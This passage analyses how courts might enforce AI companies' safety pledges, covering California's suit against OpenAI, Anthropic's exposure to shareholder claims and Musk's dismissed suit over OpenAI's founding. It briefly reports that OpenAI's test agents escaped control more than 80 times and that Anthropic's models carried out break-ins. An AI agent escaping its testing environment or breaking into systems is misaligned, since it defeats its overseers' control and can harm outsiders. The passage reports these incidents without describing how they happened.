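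Laws against deceiving consumers apply to some AI pledges much more easily than others. If a company tells the public that it tests its models under constant supervision and it doesn't, the statement is false when it is made. A promise about future conduct, such as a pause, is harder to challenge, because a company that meant it and later changed its mind has not necessarily deceived anyone. The promise must also matter to customers, and few people choose a chatbot because of its safety framework.

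California is now trying this route under state law. Its attorney general, Rob Bonta, subpoenaed OpenAI in September 2026 and sued it on November 16, according to the Los Angeles Times' *California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public* (2026). Bonta's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* accuses OpenAI of assuring the public that it tested experimental models in secure environments under constant oversight, when it "failed to comply with its own internal policies" and missed signs that its agents had escaped. The complaint's title page cites the state's unfair competition and public nuisance laws, but not SB 53. Public nuisance law covers conduct that endangers a whole community.

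Bonta probably gains from relying on the older laws. He could seek only fines under SB 53, but under the older laws he is asking the court to change how OpenAI operates and to make it give up any profits from the alleged misconduct. He also wants $2,500 from each defendant for each violation, according to IBTimes UK's *California Sues OpenAI as 'Public Nuisance' Over Alleged Safety Failures*. The total would depend on how violations are counted. For example, each defendant would owe $25,000 if the court counted ten misleading statements, or $250 million if it counted 100,000 misled customers.

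OpenAI responded that the suit singled it out for a problem every major AI company has found, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). It cited its published investigations and stronger safeguards. The state also complains that OpenAI answered its subpoenas mostly with public material and redacted messages. Even so, OpenAI told the state that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. That figure counts incidents the company itself reported, not confirmed attacks on outsiders.

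At least eight other states were already suing OpenAI over ChatGPT's effects on its users. Florida's suit, filed in June, also names Altman personally, according to PPC Land (2026). In September the state asked for a temporary injunction, and Digital Policy Alert (2026) lists the request as undecided.

### When a broken promise misleads investors

Anthropic's shares began trading in November 2026, so its promises can now expose it to claims from public shareholders. A company is liable for materially false statements in a prospectus even if it did not intend to deceive, though it can avoid paying for losses that had other causes. For most later statements, shareholders must show that the company knew a statement was false or was reckless about whether it was true, and that the statement caused them to lose money. These rules protect investors, so people harmed by a dangerous model could not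 use them unless they also owned the shares.

Two decisions by the federal appeals court in San Francisco suggest how such suits might go. In 2017 it rejected a claim by Hewlett-Packard's shareholders after the chief executive broke the company's ethics code, because the code expressed aspirations and did not guarantee that everyone obeyed it. In 2023 it let Facebook's shareholders pursue a claim that the company had described the misuse of users' data as something that might happen when it already had.

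A company that tells investors it "aims" to build AI safely is therefore fairly secure legally, which gives its lawyers another reason to prefer such wording. A warning can be riskier. Anthropic told investors that its models might develop faster than its safety measures, and that warning might be misleading if shareholders could show that this had already happened and that Anthropic knew. Anthropic had publicly disclosed its models' break-ins before the sale, which would help its defence.

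### Musk's suit over OpenAI's founding promises

Elon Musk gave OpenAI $38 million in its early years and sued in 2024, accusing its leaders of turning a charity into a business for their own gain. He wanted OpenAI and Microsoft to pay the nonprofit up to $150 billion, Altman and Brockman to be removed from their posts, and the for-profit company to be broken up, according to Michigan Public (2026). OpenAI's lawyer argued that the gifts had no conditions attached, so Musk had no charitable trust to enforce.

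The court never decided who was right about the promises. On May 18, 2026, after three weeks of testimony and about two hours of deliberation, an advisory jury found that Musk had missed the three-year deadline for suing. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers accepted the finding and dismissed the claims, according to OPB's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026). Musk's lawyer reserved the right to appeal. The Daily Record's *Elon Musk loses lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026) reports that the judge suggested he would struggle on appeal, because whether he had missed the deadline was a question of fact and there was "substantial" evidence for the jury's finding.

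The dispute over the deadline shows why it is hard to enforce a promise that a company abandons gradually. A donor who sues at the first sign of change may be unable to show a breach, but may miss the deadline by waiting for proof. OpenAI argued that Musk's direct donations ended in 2017 and that it set up its for-profit company in 2019. Musk replied that the breach was complete, or at least clear to him, only when Microsoft invested $10 billion in 2023 and OpenAI, in his account, removed the limits on profits. The Daily Journal reports that the judge had twice let the case continue because the parties disagreed about these facts.

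State attorneys general are in a stronger position because they can intervene before a charity's assets change hands, as the attorneys general of California and Delaware did during OpenAI's restructuring.

### How few rulings there are

No court appears to have decided yet whether an AI company broke a safety pledge. Musk's suit was decided on whether he filed in time, and the rulings on Anthropic's supply chain risk designation concerned the government's power to punish a supplier for keeping its limits. California's and Florida's suits were still pending in autumn 2026.

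California's case could decide whether a company's general assurances about safety are definite enough to mislead the public, and whether a judge can order a developer to change how it trains and tests models. If the state loses because OpenAI's assurances were too vague, other companies will have a good reason to keep theirs vague. The two sides may also settle before a judge rules, which would give California a binding agreement with OpenAI but no court guidance on other companies' promises.
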